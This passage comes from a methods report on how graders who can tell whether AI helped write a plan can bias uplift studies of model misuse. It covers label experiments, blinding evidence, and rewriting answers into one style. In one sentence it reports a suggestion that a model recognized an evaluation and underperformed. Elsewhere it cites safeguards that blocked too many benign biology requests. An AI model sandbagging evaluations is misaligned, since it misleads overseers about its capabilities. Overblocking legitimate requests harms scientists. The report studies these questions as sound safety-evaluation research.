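Other graders may expect AI to improve a plan. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected 87 comments crediting AI with better or more readable writing, and readers who knew more about AI reacted more positively to its use. Haverals and Martin mention earlier research in which people trusted algorithms for objective forecasts but not in matters of taste. A grader who sees a technical plan as an objective matter might likewise trust AI.

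Graders in a misuse study may also worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. If they think a model supplied an ambiguous step, they might assume the step would work. This is plausible, but none of these label experiments tested it.

Graders in the same study may react in opposite ways. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosure lowered average ratings of essays and stories and often made the ratings vary more. The average δ could therefore be near zero even if one grader marks down plans they suspect AI helped with and another marks them up.

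### Does a detailed rubric leave less room for belief?

A detailed rubric should reduce δ because a grader's belief about AI help can affect only the items that require judgment. Suppose the compost rubric has ten yes-or-no items worth 1 point each. Eight are clear, such as whether the pots are the same size. The other two are borderline, such as whether the watering instructions are precise enough, and an unsuspecting grader would award each point 50% of the time. If suspicion cuts that to 35%, the expected score falls by 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 points. With five borderline items, it would fall by 0.75 points.

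None of the experiments above randomly varied both the label and the detail of the scoring guide, so the evidence is indirect. One of Haverals and Martin's styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case *e*. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. A false human label did not help it: 6 of 33 people chose it with that label, compared with 12 of 31 with the correct one. People seem to have relied on the rule, although the groups were small. The AI judges chose the faulty version 64% of the time with a human label and 29% with an AI label. Some wrongly claimed that it avoided the letter, which suggests that a checkable rule helps only when the grader checks it.

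*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* compared physicians who knew that a model had written the answers with physicians who did not. The two groups found that similar shares of the citations existed (82% and 77%), but the informed physicians judged 99% of citations relevant, compared with 86% for the others. This fits the idea that believing a model wrote an answer affects graders' judgments more than their factual checks. However, the groups assessed different answers, which may explain the gap.

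Named criteria alone do not stop graders' beliefs about AI use from affecting their scores. Cao and Zhou's students scored fidelity, fluency and completeness separately, and the effect was still large, perhaps because choosing between a 3 and a 4 for fluency is largely a matter of impression.

Asking graders to list a plan's strengths and weaknesses before scoring it might also help. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, gave AI reviewers 150 machine-learning papers and changed only each paper's statement about AI use. When the statement attributed all the work to AI, one model lowered its rating by 4.12 points out of 10 if it gave only a rating, but by 0.51 if it wrote a review first. Three of the other four language models also applied a smaller penalty after writing a review. Nobody knows whether human graders would respond the same way.

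### From essays and code to hazardous plans

If scores in the compost study have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of −0.26 standard deviations would lower a plan's score by about 0.5 points, and one of −0.65 would lower it by 1.3. The effect of −0.3 points in the compost example is smaller than either. But graders in a misuse study might react differently from the people in these experiments, for several reasons.

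A label states definitely that AI helped, while a grader who notices bold headings may only vaguely suspect it. The suspected amount of help may matter too. Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers did not significantly penalize papers for disclosed AI help with writing, coding or research, and the researchers know of no study that has tested such disclosures on human reviewers. Uplift graders also judge whether a plan would work, not whether it is moving or original.

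Graders' experience with AI could affect both how well they recognize its writing and how they judge work done with it. The readers who recognized AI articles best in Russell and colleagues' experiment used chatbots often, while the engineers who penalized AI use had not adopted it themselves. If the same pattern held among uplift graders, those most likely to recognize AI help would be least likely to change a score because of it. That would limit the effect of unblinding on scores, but no study appears to have measured both recognition and score changes in the same graders.

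### Testing a study's own graders

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical answers by language models, recommends checking whether evaluators could identify the AI's answers. This check shows how often graders recognize AI help, but not how recognizing it affects their scores. A label test can measure that effect directly.

The organizers of the compost study could collect 36 practice plans, half of them written with AI help. For each grader, a computer would randomly label 12 plans "had a language model" and 12 "had only the internet", and leave 12 unlabeled. The labels wouldn't depend on how the plans were written, so about half would be false. Different graders would see the same plan with different labels, and all would use the study's real rubric.

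Like the request for arm guesses, the test should wait until the real scores are final. Keeping the practice plans separate prevents the false labels from affecting real scores. The organizers should tell graders about the false labels afterward.

They should also check whether graders believed the labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants did. A grader may be harder to convince that someone wrote a plan full of chatbot phrases without AI. Once all the practice scores are in, each grader can state which plans they believed had AI help. Then

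δ = (mean score with AI label − mean score with internet-only label) / (share believed AI-assisted with AI label − share believed AI-assisted with internet-only label)

Suppose plans labeled as AI-assisted have a mean score of 5.56 and plans labeled as internet-only have a mean of 5.80, and graders believe that AI helped with 90% of the first group and 15% of the second. Then δ is (5.56 − 5.80)/(0.90 − 0.15) = −0.32. The formula assumes that a label changes scores only by changing whether the grader believes AI helped.

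Four graders would produce 48 scores per label. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points after the analysis accounts for differences between plans and between graders, the standard error of the difference between labels is 1.2 × √(2/48) = 0.24. The 95% interval is about ±0.5 points, so the test could detect a very large belief effect but not one of −0.3. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 points would take about 280 scores per label.

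A team that does not want to deceive its graders can compare true labels with no labels, as Akpinar and colleagues did with abstracts. Readers who knew the source rated their trust in human-written abstracts 0.40 points higher, on a scale from −2 to 2, than readers who had to guess. For wholly AI-written abstracts, the difference was only 0.03. Those who had to guess also reported looking for signs of AI, while informed readers paid more attention to the evidence. Wondering about AI may therefore change how graders read every plan, including those from the control arm.

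## How large an error can guessing the arm cause?

The error is roughly the belief effect multiplied by Youden's J. In the compost study, a belief effect of −0.3 points and a J of 0.30 would lower the measured uplift by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The error could be several times larger if the belief effect were larger or the graders guessed better.

### From one score to the difference between arms

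Write a plan's score as the sum of three parts:

score = q + s + δb

Here q is the quality of the content in points, s is the direct style effect, and b is 1 if the grader believes AI helped and 0 if not. The polished compost plan with the extra advice has q = 6.0, s = 0.5, δ = −0.3 and b = 1, so it scores 6.2.

Averaging over an arm turns b into p, the share of that arm's plans in which graders suspect AI. With capital letters for averages, the LLM arm's mean is Q_L + S_L + δp_L and the control arm's is Q_C + S_C + δp_C. Subtracting the second from the first gives

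measured uplift = (Q_L − Q_C) + (S_L − S_C) + δ(p_L − p_C)

The first bracket is the improvement in content, which the study is meant to measure. The last bracket is J, so graders' beliefs add δ × J to the uplift.

The compost graders suspect AI in 70% of the LLM-arm plans and 40% of the control plans, so J is 0.30. If δ is +0.5, suspicion adds 0.35 points to the LLM arm's mean and 0.20 to the control arm's, so the measured uplift is 0.15 points too high. If δ is −0.5, it is 0.15 points too low. The table gives the size of the error for other values. If compost scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the two larger belief effects match the penalties for advice and for translations in the label experiments.

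| Size of δ | J = 0.10 | J = 0.30 | J = 0.60 | J = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 points | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 points | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.30 |

Chance alone can cause a bigger error than most of these. With 60 plans per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift extends about 0.7 points each way. Recruiting more participants shrinks the error due to chance but not the belief error. With 3,000 plans per arm, the interval would extend 0.1 points each way, which is smaller than a belief error of 0.15 points.

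The direct style effect can partly hide the belief error. Suppose graders give polished plans an extra 0.5 points, and 60% of the LLM-arm plans and 10% of the control plans are polished. This adds 0.25 to the measured uplift. A belief error of −0.15 would bring the total error down to +0.10. If the organizers then blinded the graders perfectly but did not correct for their preference for polish, the total error would grow to +0.25.

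### When one δ is not enough

The belief effect may differ between arms. Graders might take off more points when the signs of AI are unmistakable, which will happen more often in the LLM arm. The error is then δ_L p_L − δ_C p_C. If suspicion lowers a plan's score by 0.5 points in the LLM arm and 0.2 in the control arm, the error is −0.35 + 0.08 = −0.27, almost twice as large as if the reduction were 0.5 points in both arms. Even if graders suspected AI in 55% of the plans in each arm, so that J was 0, the estimated uplift would still be about 0.17 points too low.

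In Lin and Zhang's experiment, an AI label made correct science texts less credible and incorrect ones more credible. If graders react similarly, the uplift estimate could also be wrong even when the average belief effect is near zero. Suppose suspicion lowers scores by 0.2 in the LLM arm, which has more good plans, and raises them by 0.2 in the control arm. The average belief effect is about zero, but the estimated uplift is 0.22 too low.

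Suspicion can also depend on a plan's quality. As long as δ is the same for every plan, the error is still δ × J whatever made the graders suspicious, but J grows with the true uplift when they guess from quality. If graders guess "LLM" only because a plan is good, J is about 0.20 for a true uplift of 1 point and about 0.38 for 2 points. With δ at −0.5, the errors are −0.10 and −0.19, or about a tenth of the uplift in each case. Unlike guessing from style, guessing from quality therefore cannot create an apparent uplift where none exists, though it can shrink or inflate a real one.

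Finally, graders differ in how well they recognize AI writing and how much they penalize it, so a study should multiply each grader's own δ and J before averaging. The four graders whose J values were 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.00 have an average J of 0.30. Suppose two of them take a full point off suspected plans and the other two take off nothing, so the average δ is −0.5. If the two who recognize AI best penalize it, the error is (−0.70 − 0.40)/4, or about −0.28. If the other two penalize it, the error is about −0.03. Multiplying the averages gives −0.15, which is wrong in both cases.

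### Could belief alone explain a published uplift?

Dividing an uplift by J gives the belief effect, δ, that would produce all of it. OpenAI reported accuracy uplifts of 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 points for students. It did not measure J, so the compost study's value of 0.30 is only an illustration. At that value, δ would have to be about 2.9 points (0.88/0.30) to explain the biologists' uplift and about 0.83 points (0.25/0.30) to explain the students'.

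An effect of 2.9 points is almost a third of the range of a scale from 1 to 10, and far larger than the label experiments suggest. An effect of 0.83 is less extreme. But both would require graders to raise the scores of work they suspected was AI-assisted, and most label experiments found a penalty or no effect. If graders instead penalized such work, with a δ of −0.5, the uplifts without the belief error would be 1.03 and 0.40. If graders could identify the arm of every answer, J would be 1 and the required belief effects would equal the uplifts themselves. Belief is therefore unlikely to explain all of the biologists' uplift, though it could explain part of it.

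### Medical assessors who knew the treatment

In some medical trials, two people assess the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. If their assessments give different estimates of the treatment's benefit, the most likely reason is that one assessor knew the treatments. In the formula, J is close to 1 for that assessor and should be close to 0 for the other.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a wound had healed. The paper compared the odds ratios from blinded and unblinded assessors. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with the new treatment. On average,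 the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 36%. For example, if blinded assessment gave an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessment would give about 0.51.

In the typical trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. Compared with the blinded assessors, the unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. Their generosity did not cancel out because it was greater toward the treatment groups, much like the unequal belief effects in the compost example.

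Outcomes rated on measurement scales are closer to the scores in an uplift study. For these outcomes, the 2016 review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. This estimate comes from the 16 trials behind the 68% figure that Monaghan and colleagues cite. Blinded assessors in those trials found a benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and 0.23 is 68% of that. In the compost study, an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations would be 0.46 points if graders knew every plan's arm, and about 0.14 points if J were 0.30.

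Unblinded assessors can also favor the control. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) examined trials that measured the time until an event happened to a patient. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard control, unblinded assessors exaggerated the new treatment's benefit by 27%. In four other trials, which compared an oral drug for an eye infection with the same drug given intravenously, unblinded assessors favored the intravenous control, perhaps because they expected it to be stronger. The confidence interval for that second result just included no bias.

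Medical assessors often hope that a new treatment works. Uplift graders have no obvious reason to hope that the model helped, so any bias they have may not follow the usual direction in medicine. Even within medicine, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against correcting results by their average bias, because assessors' leanings vary unpredictably from trial to trial.

### A large study that found no bias

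*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reached a different result. The study, MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compared trials that had blinded a given group of people with trials that had not. Across the 397 trials in the comparison for assessors of subjective outcomes, estimated treatment effects did not differ on average between trials with and without blinded assessors.

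Two later reviews mostly support the earlier finding of bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) separately combined studies that compared assessments within the same trials and studies that compared different trials. Both kinds pointed to exaggerated effects. The only estimate that showed no exaggeration came from a single study that adjusted for other differences between trials and, like MetaBLIND, covered 397 trials. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) rated the evidence of exaggeration for subjective outcomes as high-certainty.

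In the table, a ratio below 1 means that unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better.

| Source | What it compared | Trials | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Same trials; yes-or-no outcomes | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | Same trials; measurement scales | 16 | Benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger (0.06 to 0.40) |
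| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2014 | Same trials; time to event, standard controls | 7 | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2014 | Same trials; time to event, oral against intravenous drug | 4 | 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials; subjective outcomes | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Same trials; yes-or-no outcomes | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
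| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials; yes-or-no outcomes, unadjusted | 1,579 in meta-analyses | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Wang and colleagues | Survey of 41 studies; subjective outcomes | Not stated | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

Part of the conflict could come from other differences in design between trials that blind their assessors and trials that don't. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may use less blinding and also find smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration by their unblinded assessors. Some assessors in the "blinded" trials may also have worked out which treatment patients received. If their J was 0.30, comparing them with fully informed assessors would reveal only 70% of the bias. Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor within the same trial avoids most of the differences between trials, but few trials have this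 design, and those that do may be unusual.

The type of outcome also matters, because an assessor's hopes can hardly change a count of deaths. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found no average bias in four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. In the 2012 analysis, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the difference could be due to chance. But outcome type cannot fully explain MetaBLIND's result, because its analysis of assessors left out objective outcomes and found a ratio of 1.10 (interval 0.75 to 1.63) for the most subjective ones.

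Those intervals are wide enough to allow a modest bias. Scoring a written plan takes a lot of judgment, so the comparisons within trials are probably the better guide for uplift studies. Those comparisons give good reason to expect that graders' beliefs will affect scores, but they can't show by how much or in which direction.

### What each kind of error costs

If graders mark down answers they suspect were written with AI help, a study can understate uplift and leave a model without safeguards it needs. OpenAI argues that such false negatives may do much more harm than false positives, because these studies are meant to warn of danger. Standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives.

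Giving higher scores to work that graders recognize as AI-assisted can lead to needless restrictions, including on scientists with legitimate questions. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested safeguards on AI assistants for biology and set a 20% limit on how often they could interfere with benign requests. The safeguards exceeded that limit in a test on 104 new pairs of requests.

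Most belief errors will not change a decision, because the uplift will be far above or below the level that calls for action. Suppose the compost study has 60 plans per arm, a standard deviation of 2 points, and the 1-point threshold that Gupta and colleagues used. The table shows how often the measured uplift would reach that threshold.

| True uplift | No belief error | Error of −0.15 | Error of +0.15 |
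|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | Under 1% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 25% | 55% |
| 1.1 | 61% | 45% | 75% |
| 2.0 | Over 99% | 99% | Over 99% |

An error of −0.15 raises the chance of missing a true uplift of 1.1 from 39% to 55%, but it barely changes the chance of missing a true uplift of 2.0.

Gupta and colleagues required two comparisons to reach the threshold, which reduces false alarms due to chance. This gives less protection against a belief error, which could push both comparisons in the same direction. When the researchers retested the model with added safeguards, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Graders who marked down suspected AI help would have made the model look safer in both rounds.

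Real results may often fall in the range where small errors matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes estimates of uplift across a complete operation as low, uncertain and not steadily rising from one model to the next. It suggests that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 may have dipped because the model recognized the trial and underperformed. A change in J could also cause such dips, since a new model's writing may be easier or harder to recognize than its predecessor's.

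A belief error can distort the result more when a study counts high scores instead of averaging all scores. OpenAI also compared how many participants in each arm scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level it set for increased concern. Suppose that, without any belief effect, scores in the compost study would follow bell curves with means of 6.0 in the LLM arm and 5.0 in the control arm, so that 16% of LLM-arm plans and 7% of control plans would score 8 or more. If graders take 0.5 points off plans they suspect came from the LLM arm, and suspicion is unrelated to quality, those shares fall to about 12% and 6%. The average uplift shrinks by 15%, from 1.0 to 0.85, but the gap in high scores shrinks by nearly 30%, from 9.2 to 6.5 percentage points.

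## Can rewriting every answer in one style hide the arm without changing the content?

Rewriting answers with a language model removes many style cues, but it also changes content, sometimes enough to affect a score. Researchers who use this method have to check the rewrites for changes in content as carefully as they grade them.

The method, called style normalization, is meant to lower J, and with it the error from graders' beliefs. The organizers give every text from both arms to the same language model, with the same instruction to change the wording and layout but keep every step, number and qualification. A person compares each rewrite with its original and corrects any change in content. Graders see only the rewrites, so this person cannot be a grader.

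A perfect rewriter would turn the hurried and the polished compost plans shown earlier into nearly the same text, because they contain the same steps. Graders would probably still notice that a model had produced the wording. The organizers should tell them that a model rewrote every plan, so they don't treat AI phrasing as a sign of the LLM arm.

Of the uplift trials compared earlier, none reported using style normalization. Amazon's study came closest, but its facilitators only removed remarks that revealed the use of a model.

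### Research ideas in one style

An early example is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which tested whether AI can think of good research projects. In the study, 49 researchers each wrote one project proposal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated proposals on the same topics. All the proposals followed a template with sections such as "Motivation" and "Fallback Plan". A language model then put them into one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

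The instruction allowed the model to change wording, punctuation and layout, and required it to replace informal phrases with vocabulary like the template's. It prohibited dropping sections, examples or any other detail. But it also required two small changes to the content, which were deleting numbered citations and replacing older versions of the AI models Claude and LLaMA with the latest ones. Updating the versions corrects an outdated detail in the researcher's answer, and a rewriter should not give that kind of help in an uplift study.

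One of the researchers compared every human proposal with its rewrite to check that nothing was lost. The paper mentions no such check for the AI proposals. In a small test, expert judges were 50% accurate at telling AI ideas from human ones, as expected from guessing. Length may still have been a clue, since the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. The paper does not specify whether those counts came before or after rewriting, but an instruction to keep every detail would have preserved much of the gap.

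The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. The 50% result makes it less likely that they were responding to recognizable AI prose, though a small test can miss a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas, each of which took about 100 hours. As proposals, the AI ideas had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Once the projects were finished, new blind reviewers gave the AI ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Even though the proposals had been put into one style, the AI ideas had still looked better on paper than they turned out to be.

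### How much style disappears

Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, measured what rewriting removes by trying to trace anonymous peer reviews to their writers. For each of 298 reviews, their program ranked a median of 414 papers by how likely each was to be the reviewer's own. It compared the review's content and writing style with each paper and its authors' replies to reviewers. GPT-6 Luna then produced a light rewrite of each review, which corrected the language and kept the wording where possible, and a heavy rewrite, which changed the phrasing and sentence structure throughout.

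| Version of the review | Style information | Content information | Own paper ranked first | Own paper in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 bits | 1.12 bits | 34.6% | 63.4% |
| Light rewrite | 0.37 bits | 1.12 bits | 22.1% | 56.7% |
| Heavy rewrite | 0.17 bits | 1.09 bits | 20.5% | 49.7% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 5.3% |

One bit of information doubles the probability that the program assigns to the right paper, compared with a random guess. On average, style therefore multiplied that probability by about 1.35 in the original reviews and 1.13 after heavy rewriting. Heavy rewriting removed 60% of the style information, while light rewriting removed only 14%, so correcting grammar and spelling alone is unlikely to hide the arm.

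The content of the reviews still revealed who wrote them after heavy rewriting, because people review with the same expertise they use in their own papers. This should matter less in an uplift study, where everyone writes about the same task. But a model may give many participants the same unusual suggestion, and a grader who finds it in 20 compost plans may guess that those participants used the model. Rewriting cannot remove that clue without removing part of the plan.

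*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) went further and rewrote sentences from AI-written peer reviews in two stages to make their style neutral. In the first, GPT-4o removed features such as first-person pronouns, formal openings, emphatic adjectives and hedges. In the second, it reduced each sentence to a plain statement of 12 to 18 words. For example, advice to add a type of experiment became a statement that the paper lacked it. The share of sentences with hedges such as "may" fell from 23.9% to under 1%, and formal transitions disappeared. Passive voice fell from 13.9% to 3.2% in the first stage but rose to 8.9% in the second, so a later round of rewriting can undo part of an earlier one.

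The researchers then tested whether a program could tell if the idea in a sentence came from a person, a model or both. On reviews written by GPT-4o, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, fell from 94 to 79 after the first stage and 67 after the second. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from the neutralized style itself. Zou and colleagues left the human-written reviews unedited, so that style could show that a sentence was not purely human work. An uplift study must avoid this by rewriting every answer, including those written without a model.

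Both programs had learned from texts in their original style and might have done better if retrained on rewrites. Graders get some of that training by reading one rewritten plan after another.

The choice of rewriter matters too. Van Nuenen tried to match rewritten personal stories to their originals by style alone, and succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 0.3% by chance. Gemini removed more of the individual style, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the originals, with a mean similarity of 0.84 compared with 0.90 for GPT-5.4. Identical texts would score 1, and random pairs of stories scored 0.22. A rewriter that hides the arm better may therefore change the content more.

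### How the content can change

Van Nuenen takes these similarity scores as evidence that the rewrites mainly changed form. But a rewritten technical plan can score high and still contain a serious new error. If a rewriter changed the amount of water in the polished compost plan from 50 ml to 500 ml, the two versions would share 86 of their 87 words, and any general measure would rate them as nearly identical. Yet half a liter every other day would leave small pots waterlogged, and the seedlings might rot. A horticulturist would mark the participant's plan down for the rewriter's mistake.

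*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a recipe's butter goes from 200 to 800 grams. The researchers wrote separate scoring programs for 52 kinds of document to catch such changes. General similarity measures, including a language model acting as judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in those scores. The researchers also had models edit documents and then reverse the edits. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8 out of 100 and GPT-5.4's scored 94.3. These edits were harder than a change of style, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But if each plan has 50 important details, even a 1% error rate would change, on average, one detail in every two plans.

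A model asked to make only small changes can still change the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues had Claude Haiku correct the grammar of student essays, using an expert's feedback. One student had written that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "cons". In the edited version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is the opposite claim.

Rewriting can also remove words that show reasoning, a loss that is easier to overlook. In van Nuenen's study, models used words such as "because" and "therefore" less often in their rewrites (d = −0.47), and still did so when asked to preserve the author's voice. In a plan, a "because" may be the only evidence that the participant understood why a step was necessary.

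Models also add ideas. Zou and colleagues asked models only to paraphrase human reviews, and GPT-4o rated about 2% of its own sentences and 7% to 8% of DeepSeek-V3.1's as only partly supported by the original. At 2%, about a third of 20-sentence plans would contain at least one such sentence.

It might seem that these changes would cancel out if they were equally common in both arms. They do not. Suppose the compost rubric has ten one-point items, and control plans earn 5.0 points on average and LLM-arm plans 6.0. If the rewriter supplies a tenth of the missing points, the averages rise to 5.5 and 6.4, because the control plans had more to gain. If it instead loses a tenth of the points already earned, they fall to 4.5 and 5.4. Either way, the uplift shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9. For a rewriter that supplies a share *a* of the missing points and loses a share *b* of the earned ones,

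uplift after rewriting = (1 − a − b) × uplift before rewriting

The rewriter will probably change control plans more than LLM-arm plans, which would make the distortion worse. A hurried control plan is further from a model's usual style than a plan that a model helped to write. In van Nuenen's experiment, transcripts of speech lost far more of their contractions (d = −1.15) than written recollections that were already fairly formal (d = −0.11). If the rewriter supplied 20% of the missing points in the control arm and 5% in the LLM arm, the averages would be 6.0 and 6.2, and most of the uplift would be gone.

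A cleanup with fixed rules avoids this danger. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a program that converted special characters and markup in scientific abstracts to plain text. The program altered 46.2% of the AI rewrites and 17.1% of the human-written abstracts. This imbalance is harmless as long as the rules affect only typography. However, the cleanup removes only the most visible cues, because it leaves vocabulary, grammar and length unchanged.

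### When the rewriter refuses

In a misuse study, a model asked to rewrite a plan may decline because the subject is dangerous. Even harmless text can trigger safeguards. When Wang and Luo used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare ordinary peer reviews with candidate papers, it declined 551 of 5,957 requests (9.2%), and repeating the requests seldom helped. The refusals were concentrated in 42 of the 298 reviews. The OpenAI models they used declined no requests.

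Leaving out the plans that a model refuses to rewrite could bias the uplift estimate. The most detailed and workable plans are the most likely to trigger a refusal, and if the model being tested helped participants, more of those plans will be in the LLM arm. Grading them in their original style would show graders that they were unusual. The organizers could use a model that lacks the safeguards behind these refusals, run on a secure system, or have a person rewrite the refused plans under the same instruction. They should choose the method before they see which plans are affected.

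### Checking the rewrites

A second language model can help check the rewrites, but it needs precise instructions. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the altered passage still meant the same as the original. They then judged a version that kept the altered sentence but reworded the text around it. Finally, they judged the reworded version again, using a checklist that covered every claim, qualification, frequency and cause.

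| Model checking the text | Wrongly approved, only the planted change | Wrongly approved, surrounding text reworded | Wrongly approved, reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

A change that is obvious in an otherwise identical text is easy to miss when the rest is reworded too, and people who check rewrites may have the same difficulty. The checklist helped all four models, but it may also make a checker reject good rewrites. Kaliutau did not test for this with full paraphrases. In a review of 24 of the reworded passages, 20 appeared to contain a change of meaning besides the planted one. The rewriter was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might make fewer of these unplanned changes.

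An uplift team can test its procedure by planting errors. The organizers of the compost study could write 40 practice plans in a hurried style and 40 in a polished one, each with one deliberate mistake, such as giving one compost more water than the others. They would rewrite and check these plans the same way as the real ones, then count how many mistakes remain. Other practice plans could include a correct but unusual detail, or leave out a step that the rewriter might add.

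Errors should survive the rewriting equally often in both styles. If all 40 errors survive in the polished plans but only 34 of 40 survive in the hurried ones, the procedure is improving the kind of plan that the control arm tends to write. Even if all 40 survive in a group, the procedure may not be harmless, because one that removes 7% of errors would still leave all 40 in place about 5% of the time.

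### Is clarity part of the help?

If a control participant writes "water them every few days", the rewriter might change it to "water every three days", which is more precise than the original. Leaving the phrase vague preserves the content but also preserves a difference in quality. The rewriter's instructions have to require it to keep ambiguities, and the checker has to treat a resolved ambiguity as a change of content.

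Whether a study should remove differences in clarity depends on who would carry out the plan in the scenario the study represents. Someone who writes a plan for their own use may know exactly what "every few days" means, and a chatbot's tidy headings would add little to their chance of success. But if another person has to follow the plan, removing good organization could hide a real benefit of the model.

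Whether polish counts as a benefit of the model also depends on what people without the model could do. If someone could write a rough plan alone and then have a freely available program tidy it up, the polish is not a benefit of the model under test. The organizers should decide which of these situations they mean to study before they see any scores. Scores for the rewrites come closer to measuring content alone than scores for the originals, which also reflect presentation.

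### Scoring both versions

Before relying on the rewrites, the organizers should ask graders to guess which arm each one came from and compare the resulting J with its value for the originals. J will probably stay above zero because graders can still guess from quality, which alone could give a J of about 0.20 in the compost study. If J falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the rewriting may have removed most of the style cues graders were using.

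The organizers can also have different graders score the two versions, so that nobody reads the same plan twice. In the compost study, two graders could score the rewrites of plans 1 to 60 and then the originals of plans 61 to 120, while two others score the rewrites of plans 61 to 120 and then the originals of plans 1 to 60. Each half should contain the same number of plans from each arm. All four graders should finish the rewrites first, because the originals would show them what the two arms' writing looks like.

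Suppose the LLM arm leads by 1.2 points on the original answers and 0.9 on the rewrites. Presentation accounts for the full 0.3-point drop only if the rewriter left the content unchanged. If the rewriter instead filled in 5% of the points each answer had missed and lost 5% of those it had earned, a content uplift of 1.0 would shrink to 0.9, and presentation would account for only 0.2 points of the original lead.

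Even with the content intact, the 0.3 combines the direct style effect with the error from graders' beliefs, because rewriting removes both at once. If J is 0.30 on the originals and zero on the rewrites, each row of this table would produce the same result:

| Belief effect (δ) | Belief error (δ × 0.30) | Direct style effect on the uplift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.15 | +0.45 | 0.30 |
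| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| +0.5 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.30 |

In the first row, graders mark down suspected AI help but are strongly impressed by polish, while in the last row they like both. Telling which row applies requires a separate estimate of δ, for example from the test with randomly labeled practice plans.

The comparison also takes a lot of grading. Suppose different graders' scores for the same plan have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as in the label test. If each version of the 120 plans got one score, the 95% interval around the 0.3 would extend about 0.6 points each way. Narrowing it to 0.2 points each way would take about nine scores per version of every plan.

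## Which other study designs reduce the problem, and what do they cost?

Researchers can avoid most style cues by measuring something other than writing, such as the result of a laboratory procedure. This costs far more than grading written plans, and too few participants may succeed for a useful comparison. If a study needs written answers, researchers can restrict the format of the answers, score each step separately, adjust scores for length or use automated graders. All of these methods leave some cues in place, and some of the methods can hide real uplift.

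### Measuring results in the laboratory

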